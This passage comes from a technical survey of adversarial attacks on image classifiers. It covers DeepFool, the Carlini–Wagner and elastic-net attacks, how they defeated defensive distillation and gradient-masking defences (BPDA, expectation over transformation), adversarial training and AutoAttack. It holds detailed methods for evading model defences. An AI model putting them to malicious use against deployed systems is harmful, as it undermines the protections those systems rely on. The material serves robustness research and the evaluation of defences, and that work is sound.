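For a general norm p, with q = p/(p − 1), DeepFool divides |fₖ′| by the dual norm ‖wₖ′‖_q to choose the class. The step then becomes

rᵢ = (|f_l′| / ‖w_l′‖_q^q) |w_l′|^(q−1) sign(w_l′),

where the power, the sign and the product apply to each entry separately. For p = 2 this is the update above. For l-infinity q is 1, the power disappears and every entry moves by |f_l′| / ‖w_l′‖₁ in the direction of its sign. Other norms fall in between: for p = 3, q is 1.5 and each entry moves in proportion to the square root of its weight.

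The l-infinity step resembles FGSM with a calculated step size, but it uses the gradient of the difference between two outputs instead of the gradient of the training loss.

Under the l1 norm, each step changes a single entry. Polyak and Tremba point out that a solution reached in a few steps is therefore sparse.

### The original comparison

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks. Perturbation size is again the average l2 length as a fraction of the image's own length:

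| Network | DeepFool size | L-BFGS size | FGSM size | DeepFool time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.11 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.05 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.22 s |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 1.1 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 | 0.51 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 | 0.80 s |

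DeepFool found smaller perturbations than both other attacks on every network where they were compared. The L-BFGS perturbations were 4% to 30% larger and took at least 30 times as long to find. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

FGSM was four to six times as fast as DeepFool on the small networks and about ten times as fast on ImageNet, where it took 0.05 seconds on CaffeNet and 0.08 on GoogLeNet. The ImageNet times come from a GPU and the others from a laptop. FGSM's perturbations had 3.5 to 5 times the L2 norm of DeepFool's on the small networks, 13 times on CaffeNet and 25 times on GoogLeNet. As in the comparison with L-BFGS, the single ε and the sign step put FGSM at a disadvantage.

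A second test on the four small networks used l-infinity, the norm that suits FGSM. The gap narrowed, but FGSM's perturbations were still 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's. Using a single ε for all images again handicapped FGSM, so the test does not separate the benefit of DeepFool's repeated linearisation from the benefit of choosing a size for each image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the four small networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) on adversarial examples alone. Training on DeepFool examples increased the average minimal perturbation by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on NIN. Training on FGSM examples sometimes reduced it. FGSM training also raised NIN's error on ordinary test images from 11.5% to 21.2%, while the error after DeepFool training was 11.2%. The researchers suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. When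 they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations, the resulting network was also less robust, which supports this explanation. However, they measured robustness with DeepFool too, so the gains from training on DeepFool examples may be smaller against other attacks.

Measured robustness also depended on the attack used. In a further run, NIN was trained on FGSM examples at a lower learning rate. Its robustness appeared to improve far more when measured with FGSM than with DeepFool, and FGSM failed to detect a loss of robustness after the first extra epoch.

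### Two conditions for a minimal perturbation

*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives two conditions that a minimal l2 perturbation must meet. It must end on the decision boundary, because if it went past, a shorter perturbation in the same direction would also work. It must also be perpendicular to the boundary at that point, because otherwise the end point could move slightly along the boundary and get closer to the original image.

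In symbols, minimising ‖δ‖₂² subject to f(x + δ) = 0 leads to

δ = −λ∇f(x + δ)

for some number λ. The gradient here is the one at the end of the perturbation, whereas DeepFool's first step follows the gradient at the beginning. The two are parallel for a linear classifier but usually not for a curved one.

DeepFool doesn't guarantee that its final point lies on the decision boundary or that the perturbation is perpendicular to it. The algorithm stops at the first point with a new label, which can be well past the boundary, and the factor of 1.02 deliberately moves the point further. The angle can also be wrong because each step follows the gradient at the current point, and steps after the first don't take the original image into account. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and say that it may not find the optimal perturbation. *SuperDeepFool* proves that the iterates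 converge to the boundary under conditions on the gradient, but the proof doesn't cover the angle. The paper also reports measurements of both kinds of error in real networks. Later attacks, such as the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, add a pull back towards the original image.

On the curved example, the 0.667 perturbation fails both conditions. Shortening it to 0.466 puts it on the boundary, which satisfies the first condition, but it is still about 5 degrees from the perpendicular. The continued Newton iteration also ends on the boundary, but its perturbation is about 7 degrees from the perpendicular, which is why it is slightly longer.

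A perturbation can meet both conditions and still be far from minimal. The point (0.816, −0.913) lies on the boundary, on the opposite side of the ellipse, and the line to it from (0.5, 0.5) meets the boundary at a right angle. No nearby boundary point is closer to (0.5, 0.5), but the distance is 1.448, about three times the minimum. The conditions can show that a perturbation is too long but can't prove that it is the shortest.

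The perpendicular condition also assumes a smooth boundary and no limits on pixel values. In a ReLU network, the boundary has corners, where there is no single perpendicular direction. A fully white pixel can't get brighter, so the smallest valid perturbation may not be perpendicular to the boundary. The original DeepFool problem doesn't include these limits, and clipping its result to the valid range may restore the original label.

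### Multiplying the logits by a constant

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number s changes neither the labels nor the decision boundary, so the minimal perturbation stays the same, and so does DeepFool's step. Both fₖ′ and wₖ′ are multiplied by s, so the ratio |fₖ′| / ‖wₖ′‖₂ is unchanged and the attack chooses the same class. The step is |f_l′| w_l′ / ‖w_l′‖₂², and its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by s². For example, a score difference of 10 with weights (3, 4) gives a step of length 2, and so does a difference of 1,000 with weights (300, 400). The scaling also cancels for the other norms.

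Attacks that use the training loss do not have this property. In the one-dimensional L-BFGS example, where the margin falls from 2 to 2 − r, the right penalty weight was c = 0.5. Doubling the logits changes it to 1, although the distance is still 2. For large s, the computed gradient can vanish. If s is 100, the starting margin becomes 200 and the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. The computed loss gradient is then zero, so a sign attack has no direction to follow.

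DeepFool has this advantage only when it works on the logits. Mickisch and colleagues write the update in terms of softmax probabilities. For two classes with logit margin m, the difference between the probabilities is tanh(m/2), and linearising it gives a step of length sinh(m) / ‖∇m‖₂ instead of m / ‖∇m‖₂. If the margin is a linear function of the input and equals 4, this step is almost seven times as long as needed. Doubling the logits makes it about 186 times as long as needed.

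Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the average distance to the decision boundary during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance jumped in the first epoch, then shrank while accuracy improved. When the attack failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again. Logits tend to grow during training, which would make steps based on probabilities longer, so this error would probably have hidden the decline rather than produced it.

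## 2016–2017: The Carlini–Wagner attack and defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, inadvertently made a network's logits much larger, which caused the computed loss gradients to vanish. For several months, it appeared to stop existing attacks almost completely. Carlini and Wagner then built an attack that works on the logits, and it succeeded on every image they tried.

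### Training at one temperature and testing at another

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used a softmax with a temperature T:

p_i = e^(f_i/T) / (the sum of e^(f_k/T) over all classes k).

T is normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 20. Defensive distillation has four steps:

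1. Train a first network at a high T on the ordinary labels.
2. Run it on the training images at the same T and record its probabilities, for example 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, again at the high T.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network.

They hoped the recorded probabilities would keep the second network from overfitting the training images and so make it less sensitive to small changes in its input.

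Their test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted l0 attack. JSMA differentiates the network's outputs with respect to every input entry, picks the pair of entries that most favours the target class over the others, sets both to a fixed high value and repeats. An attempt succeeded if it reached the target by changing at most 112 entries, which is 14% of an MNIST image. Each success rate covers 900 attempts:

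| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed test accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) also tested FGSM at ε = 0.3. The attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 88.03% of images and a network distilled at T = 100 on less than 1.5%.

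Papernot and colleagues attributed the results to smoothing. A high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input, and they expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity at T = 1, although they noted that the idea needed further analysis. Their gradient measurements seemed to support it. At T = 100, the average gradient amplitude was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸. Gradients that small indicate probabilities extremely close to 0 and 1, but little about the distance to the decision boundary.

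### Why the loss gradient disappeared

During training, the softmax divides the logits by the temperature T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to produce the same probabilities. At test time, the softmax uses these larger logits without dividing them. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the sum of the absolute logits on MNIST and found that it averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

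Even hesitant predictions become extreme. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 55% at T = 100, the margin is 100 × log(0.55/0.45), or about 20. With two classes and a margin of m, the training loss at T = 1 is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to the margin has size 1/(1 + e^m):

| Margin | Slope of the training loss | Slope of the margin itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
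| 5 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 |

The input gradient of the loss is the input gradient of the margin multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. At a margin of 20, the loss gradient is therefore about two billionths the size of the margin gradient, although both point along the same line.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient should not by itself stop it, but in 32-bit arithmetic the gradient rounds to exactly zero above a margin of about 104. L-BFGS minimises the loss for the target label, log(1 + e^m). The slope of this loss stays close to 1 when the margin m is large, so L-BFGS would have a usable gradient in exact arithmetic. The gradient disappears if the code first computes the target's probability and rounds it to zero. This fits what Carlini and Wagner later found, that L-BFGS worked again once they divided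 the logits by T or used a loss on the logits.

JSMA failed for a different reason when it used logits. It gives every logit change equal weight. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's by 15, JSMA rejects it, even when that class's probability stays near zero. Larger logits make this problem worse. Carlini and Wagner fixed it by differentiating the softmax of the logits divided by T, and also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts on a network distilled at T = 100 and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average, though they had tuned it for the distilled network.

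Softmax saturation only partly explains why attacks fail on distilled networks. FGSM still failed after the logits were divided by the distillation temperature T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The l2 attack

For a target class t, the Carlini–Wagner attack replaces the training loss with

h(x′) = max((the largest f_k(x′) among classes other than t) − f_t(x′), −κ)

and solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

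The parameter κ sets the confidence of the wrong answer. The loss stops falling once the target class's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ, for example by 20 when κ = 20. The right setting for a minimal perturbation is κ = 0, which only requires the two logits to be equal.

Flattening the loss at this point makes the result less sensitive to the penalty weight than in the L-BFGS attack. In the earlier one-dimensional case, a perturbation of length r lowers the margin from 2 to 2 − r, so the objective is now r² + c·max(2 − r, 0). Its minimum is at r = c/2 for c below 4, which is too short to reach the decision boundary, and at exactly r = 2 for every c from 4 upwards. With a badly chosen weight, the minimum of the L-BFGS objective was as far out as r = 4.20, because its loss keeps falling as r grows. If the logits are 100 times larger, the smallest c that works drops from 4 to 0.04,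 but r is still 2.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST. With random targets, the margin loss gave an average l2 distance of 3.47 and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, gave 4.35, both with 100% success. A loss based on the target's probability succeeded only 55% of the time. Its slope is tiny near the original image and large near the boundary, so a weight c big enough to start the search is far too big later on. For this loss, c averaged about a million.

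To keep pixels in range, the attack optimises a new variable w with

x′ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2.

Every w gives a valid pixel between 0 and 1, so the optimiser needs no separate constraint. Pixels near black or white change more slowly, since x′ moves by 2x′(1 − x′) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for one at 0.99. The tanh formula is mostly a convenience, because clipping pixels after each step gave a slightly smaller average distance in the same MNIST test (3.41, compared with 3.47 for tanh).

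The attack uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that scales each entry's step using running averages of that entry's gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster.

Carlini and Wagner use an outer binary search to look for the smallest c that produces the target label. If c is large, the first steps move toward the target class and do little to limit distance, so the descent may settle in a poor local minimum. They also suggest several random starting points to avoid bad minima. Finally, they round the pixels to the 256 permitted levels and, if rounding undoes the attack, adjust pixels one at a time.

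### The l0 and l-infinity versions

The l0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and runs the l2 attack. For each pixel it multiplies the gradient of h by the change made, which estimates how much that change helped. It restores the least useful pixel to its original value, freezes it and runs the l2 attack again from the previous solution. The process ends when the l2 attack fails on the pixels that remain. JSMA instead starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it.

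Penalising the largest change directly works badly for l-infinity. If two entries have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, only the 0.5 is penalised, so the optimiser reduces it while the other grows, and the two keep alternating as the largest. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise the amount by which each change exceeds a threshold τ. They start at τ = 1 and reduce it by 10% whenever all changes fit below it. Getting from 1 to 0.01 takes 44 reductions, each followed by another optimisation.

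### Results with and without distillation

These are the average perturbation sizes for random targets. Every attack that did not fail outright succeeded on all images:

| Attack | MNIST | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| JSMA on logits, l0 | 56 | failed | 58 | failed |
| JSMA on probabilities, l0 | 45 | failed | 110 | failed |
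| Carlini–Wagner l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Carlini–Wagner l-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Iterated sign, l-infinity | 0.19 | failed | 0.014 | failed |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This fits their MNIST results, where they found no correlation between temperature and average distance (−0.05). On CIFAR-10, however, the average l2 distance rose by about 80%. Distillation may have moved the decision boundary somewhat, or the attack may have found poorer solutions. The increase is still far smaller than expected from the JSMA success rates.

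The Carlini–Wagner l2 attack also found smaller perturbations than DeepFool on ordinary networks. With the easiest target, its average distance was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. Finding the easiest target means attacking all nine wrong classes, which takes nine times as much computation as attacking one. DeepFool was among the attacks that failed on distilled networks, because the softmax gradient was zero. A version that uses logits would not have had this problem.

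The l-infinity attack had less of an advantage. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, its perturbations averaged 0.0092, larger than the iterated sign attack's 0.0078.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the defended network's gradients. Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, and a higher κ makes this more likely. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, but achieving the same rate from an ordinary network to a distilled one required κ = 40. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence, describes it as one of several mechanisms that mask gradients, and proposes a variant.

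### The cost, and what a shorter search loses

In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 200,000 gradients (400,000 queries) per image and target. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes the default setting as 9 rounds of 1,000 steps, or 18,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner reported that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier l2 and l-infinity attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) later reported comparable results up to 37 times faster.

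Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so much of the longer search is there for the other 8%. Many implementations end a round early once it stops improving.

Cutting the search much further causes errors in both loops, as the one-dimensional example shows. Suppose plain gradient descent minimises r² + c·max(2 − r, 0) with a step size of 0.01. At c = 5, r first passes 2 after 80 steps. A 50-step run ends at 1.59 and fails, so the binary search raises c even though it is already large enough. At c = 100, r reaches 2.94 after three steps and then shrinks by 2% per step. Stopping after five steps leaves a perturbation of 2.82, which is 41% longer than the minimum of 2.

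*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), which introduced the DDN attack, compared it with Carlini–Wagner runs of only 100 steps, either in one round or in four rounds of 25. Because the original Carlini–Wagner settings assume a much longer search, the paper tuned these short runs with a grid search over five learning rates and seven values of c for each dataset. The count of 100 steps per image does not include this tuning.

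*Towards Leveraging the Information of Gradients in Optimization-based Adversarial Attack* (2018) presented another rival attack. In one test, the rival used 34% as many iterations as a Carlini–Wagner run and found perturbations 41% as large. A longer Carlini–Wagner run, with four to five times the rival's iterations, still gave perturbations 66% larger than the rival's. The rival's developers reported these figures, but they show that the Carlini–Wagner attack's reputation for small perturbations does not necessarily hold for short runs.

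### An l1 version: the elastic-net attack

Chen and colleagues added an l1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective:

minimise c·h(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

After each gradient step, the elastic-net attack moves every pixel back towards its original value by β, or restores it if it has changed by β or less, so many pixels end up unchanged. With β = 0.001 and an original value of 0.5, a pixel at 0.503 moves to 0.502 and one at 0.5004 returns to 0.5. Setting β to zero gives the l2 attack.

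The tanh variable does not work well here. When β was raised from 0 to 0.01 on MNIST, the average l1 size fell only from 22.46 to 22.27 with tanh, but from 22.63 to 13.56 with the shrinking step.

With β = 0.001 and a final choice of the successful example with the smallest l1 size, the averages for random targets were:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner l1 | Elastic-net l1 | Carlini–Wagner l2 | Elastic-net l2 |
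|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 22.46 | 14.11 | 1.97 | 2.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.62 | 6.07 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | 232.2 | 40.9 | 0.71 | 1.60 |

The elastic-net and Carlini–Wagner attacks both succeeded every time, with the same 9 rounds of 1,000 steps. The elastic-net attack also broke distilled networks at every temperature tested. Its examples transferred better than the Carlini–Wagner attack's from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one, with a success rate of nearly 99% at κ = 50, compared with a peak of about 88%.

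### MiniFool: distance in units of measurement error

In physics data, equal changes to two inputs may not be equally plausible, because instruments measure some quantities more precisely than others. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, therefore divide each change by its measurement uncertainty σ_i. Their attack uses Adam to minimise

(1/N) × (the sum of (δ_i / (sσ_i))² over all N inputs) + (p(x + δ) − g)².

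Here p is the network's score for the class it originally chose, g is the desired score, usually 0, and s scales the uncertainties. Multiplying the objective by s² shows that s² plays the same role as the penalty weight c. Flek and colleagues vary s and record where the classification changes, rather than searching for one good weight.

One test of MiniFool used seven tau-neutrino candidates from IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, and assumed a 10% uncertainty in each recorded signal. One candidate changed class at s = 1 or below. The other six needed s of about 10, which corresponds to errors as large as the signals themselves. In simulations, events that the network had wrongly identified as tau neutrinos typically changed class at s around 1 or below, so the one candidate that did the same may be background. The original analysis had expected 0.5 background events among its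 candidates.

MiniFool can take a few seconds per example. Its score term also has the weakness that defensive distillation exposed, which is that its gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. For a two-class softmax with a margin of 20 and g = 0, the slope of the term with respect to the margin is about four billionths. An overconfident network could therefore appear robust to MiniFool even when a plausible measurement error would change its answer.

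## 2017–2026: Hidden gradients, adversarial training and tests of defended models

Some defences move the decision boundary farther from the input, so every successful perturbation has to be larger. Others leave the boundary roughly where it was but make the gradient a poor guide to it, which is called gradient masking. Defensive distillation was an early example. A small perturbation that fools the model still exists, but the attacker needs more queries to find it or gives up. A failed attack looks the same in both cases, and much of the work on defended models since 2017 has tried to tell them apart.

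### Three ways to lose a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three kinds of unusable gradient caused by a defence's design: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds both coordinates to the nearest 0.1 before computing the curved function from the earlier examples, f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂². At (0.5, 0.5), a tiny change to the input leaves the score at exactly 2.75, so the gradient is zero. A sign step leaves the input unchanged, since the sign of zero is zero. DeepFool can't compute a step, because it would have to divide 2.75 by a squared gradient length of zero. In a penalty search such as the Carlini–Wagner attack, the only gradient left comes from the size penalty, which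 pulls the input back to its starting point. Raising the weight c doesn't help, because it multiplies a gradient of zero.

The rounding makes the function easier to fool. If both coordinates move by slightly more than 0.35, they round to 0.9 and f falls to −0.05. Without the rounding, the smallest successful l-infinity perturbation was 0.394.

Athalye and colleagues get past such steps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the whole defended model forwards, but on the backward pass replaces the step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, a function that returns its input unchanged is close enough. The gradient at the start is then (−1, −4) again, and six sign steps of 0.06 lead to (0.86, 0.86), which the model misclassifies. Because the approximate gradients are slightly inaccurate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

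Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness when they classify, such as randomly resizing the image, so every backward pass gives a different result. If an entry's slope averages 0.1 and the randomness adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the sign from one pass is right only 54% of the time. DeepFool does worse, because the noise also inflates the gradient's length. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image behave like this, the squared length is about 100 times too large and the step covers about 1% of the distance to the boundary. In a penalty search, a single random draw can make a failing value of c look successful and move the binary search in the wrong direction.

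Averaging the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation, recovers the direction. With 400 draws, the sign in this example is right 98% of the time, but each step takes 800 queries instead of two.

Vanishing and exploding gradients appear when a defence runs the image through many stages before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the stages, so fifty stages that each halve the gradient shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A sign step still works until the numbers round to zero, but DeepFool divides by the gradient's length. With a score of 2 and a gradient of length 10⁻⁶, it takes a step of length two million, while the longest possible l2 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is about 55. Larger logits alone don't cause these oversized steps. A penalty search has to raise c about a millionfold to compensate for the small gradient.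 When gradients explode, DeepFool barely moves and c has to be tiny. The attacker can use BPDA to skip the stages on the backward pass, or search over other variables for which the gradient behaves normally.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients:

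| Defence | Gradient problem | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 46% | 9% |
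| Defense-GAN | vanishing | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | 16% | 15% |

The rows are not comparable, because the defences used different datasets and perturbation limits. Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Only the two forms of adversarial training kept their claimed robustness.

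Several of the original tests had been too weak or had left out the defence itself. The developers of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off network units, had attacked it with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step broke the defence. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random draws as computationally impossible.

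Defense-GAN resisted some attacks because it worked imperfectly. It replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version searches for the nearest image imprecisely, and its errors undid many of these attacks. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

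Thermometer encoding writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels). Its developers combined it with adversarial training and claimed 80% accuracy, but the new attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. They had trained the network against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network had never learned to resist a strong one.

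### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε ].

θ stands for the network's weights, and the average runs over the training images. The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, carried out with PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the worst loss within the budget is small for an image, no attack of that size can succeed on it. But PGD only approximates the worst case, so this training does not prove that the network resists every attack within the budget.

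For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst l-infinity perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so training maximises the margin left after subtracting this amount, which favours weights with a small l1 norm. Training a deep network requires an iterative attack at every update. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need much more capacity than networks that only have to classify clean images.

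The method also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In a simple example, one pixel of each image is black or white and matches the label 90% of the time, while 3,000 others average 0.52 for one class and 0.48 for the other, with a little independent noise. A classifier that averages the 3,000 pixels is almost always right, but at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can push every one of them across the midpoint. A robust classifier has to rely on the black or white pixel instead, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

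On CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues trained an ordinary wide network to 95% accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured 87.14% accuracy for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists the trade-off between accuracy and robustness among the limits of adversarial training, along with poor scaling to large models and little protection against kinds of perturbation not used in training.

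Attacks on adversarially trained networks still succeed, but they need larger perturbations. In Croce and Hein's tests, the Mądry network's accuracy at 8/255 was 44.04%, so about half of the images it classified correctly had an adversarial example within that distance. The median distance for correctly classified images is therefore roughly 8/255. On Carlini and Wagner's undefended CIFAR-10 network, the iterated sign attack needed an average of about 2/255. The networks differ, and one figure is a median and the other a mean, but these differences are too small to explain a fourfold gap.

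These attacks also need more steps. Mądry and colleagues found that harmful perturbations aligned less with the starting gradient as they grew, and some pointed partly against it. A single step can therefore work when the boundary is close, but an attack that must go farther has to change direction along the way. The loss also rises much less on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one. This leaves many images close to the boundary at the end of the run, where a slightly better search can change the result.

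### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers could no longer rely on the PGD results reported for a new defence, because those results depended on a step size and a loss function that the defence's developers had chosen. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which fixes these settings in advance, as a minimum test for any new defence.

Its main component is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The first step is 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed box. In a run of 100 iterations, APGD checks progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The long early periods allow a broad search, and the shorter later ones refine the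 result. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

AutoAttack runs APGD on two losses. Cross-entropy can fail when the logits are large, as distillation showed. Croce and Hein therefore added the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

DLR = −(f_y − the largest f_k among the other classes) / (f_(1) − f_(3)),

where f_(1) and f_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of (10, 8, 5) with the first class correct, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is the same. The loss turns positive when the label is wrong.

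The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 models, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. APGD with the same loss lowered it only to 54.00%, while APGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%. Targeting specific wrong classes with DLR lowered robust accuracy further, by as much as 12 points on one CIFAR-10 model.

The full sequence has four parts:

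1. APGD on cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD on a targeted form of DLR, for 100 iterations against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm attack, against the same number of classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, with 5,000 queries.

APGD takes two queries per iteration, so the cross-entropy run takes about 200 and the DLR runs 1,800. If FAB also takes two per iteration, an image that survives every attack needs about 8,800. An image that falls to the first attack needs at most about 200, because the later attacks run only on images that are still classified correctly. The average number of queries therefore rises with robustness. If two models are 90% accurate on clean images and every successful attack comes in the first run, testing the one with 20% robust accuracy takes about 1,900 queries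 per image, and testing the one with 70% takes about 6,200. Scionis and colleagues counted up to 7,566 in their l2 tests. These counts are for one value of ε, so a search for the smallest successful ε would multiply them.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, where it missed the published figure by 0.03 points. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Three CIFAR-10 models show why the sequence needs several attacks (robust accuracy in per cent, at a limit of about 8/255):

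| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Changed training loss, 2020 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other and outperform the attack that uses only the model's outputs, as expected when the gradients are reliable. The cross-entropy attack alone would have made the second model look almost perfectly robust. On the third model, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the output-only attack did best.

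*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack called BETA matches AutoAttack's results on CIFAR-10 using a standard optimiser and no restarts.

### Attacks built for one defence

Testing a defence with a fixed set of attacks can still overestimate its robustness. k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) replaces ReLU units with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. By design, tiny changes to the input alter which outputs are kept, so the classifier's score changes abruptly and the gradient is accurate only very close to the input.

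Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, whereas AutoAttack had reduced a similar network's accuracy only to 18.5%. The adapted attack used about four million queries per image, counting forward and backward passes. The defence made the search about 20,000 times as long as an ordinary 100-step attack, but small perturbations could still fool the network. Athalye and colleagues argue that extra attack time should not count as robustness, and by that standard k-WTA made adversarial training worse.

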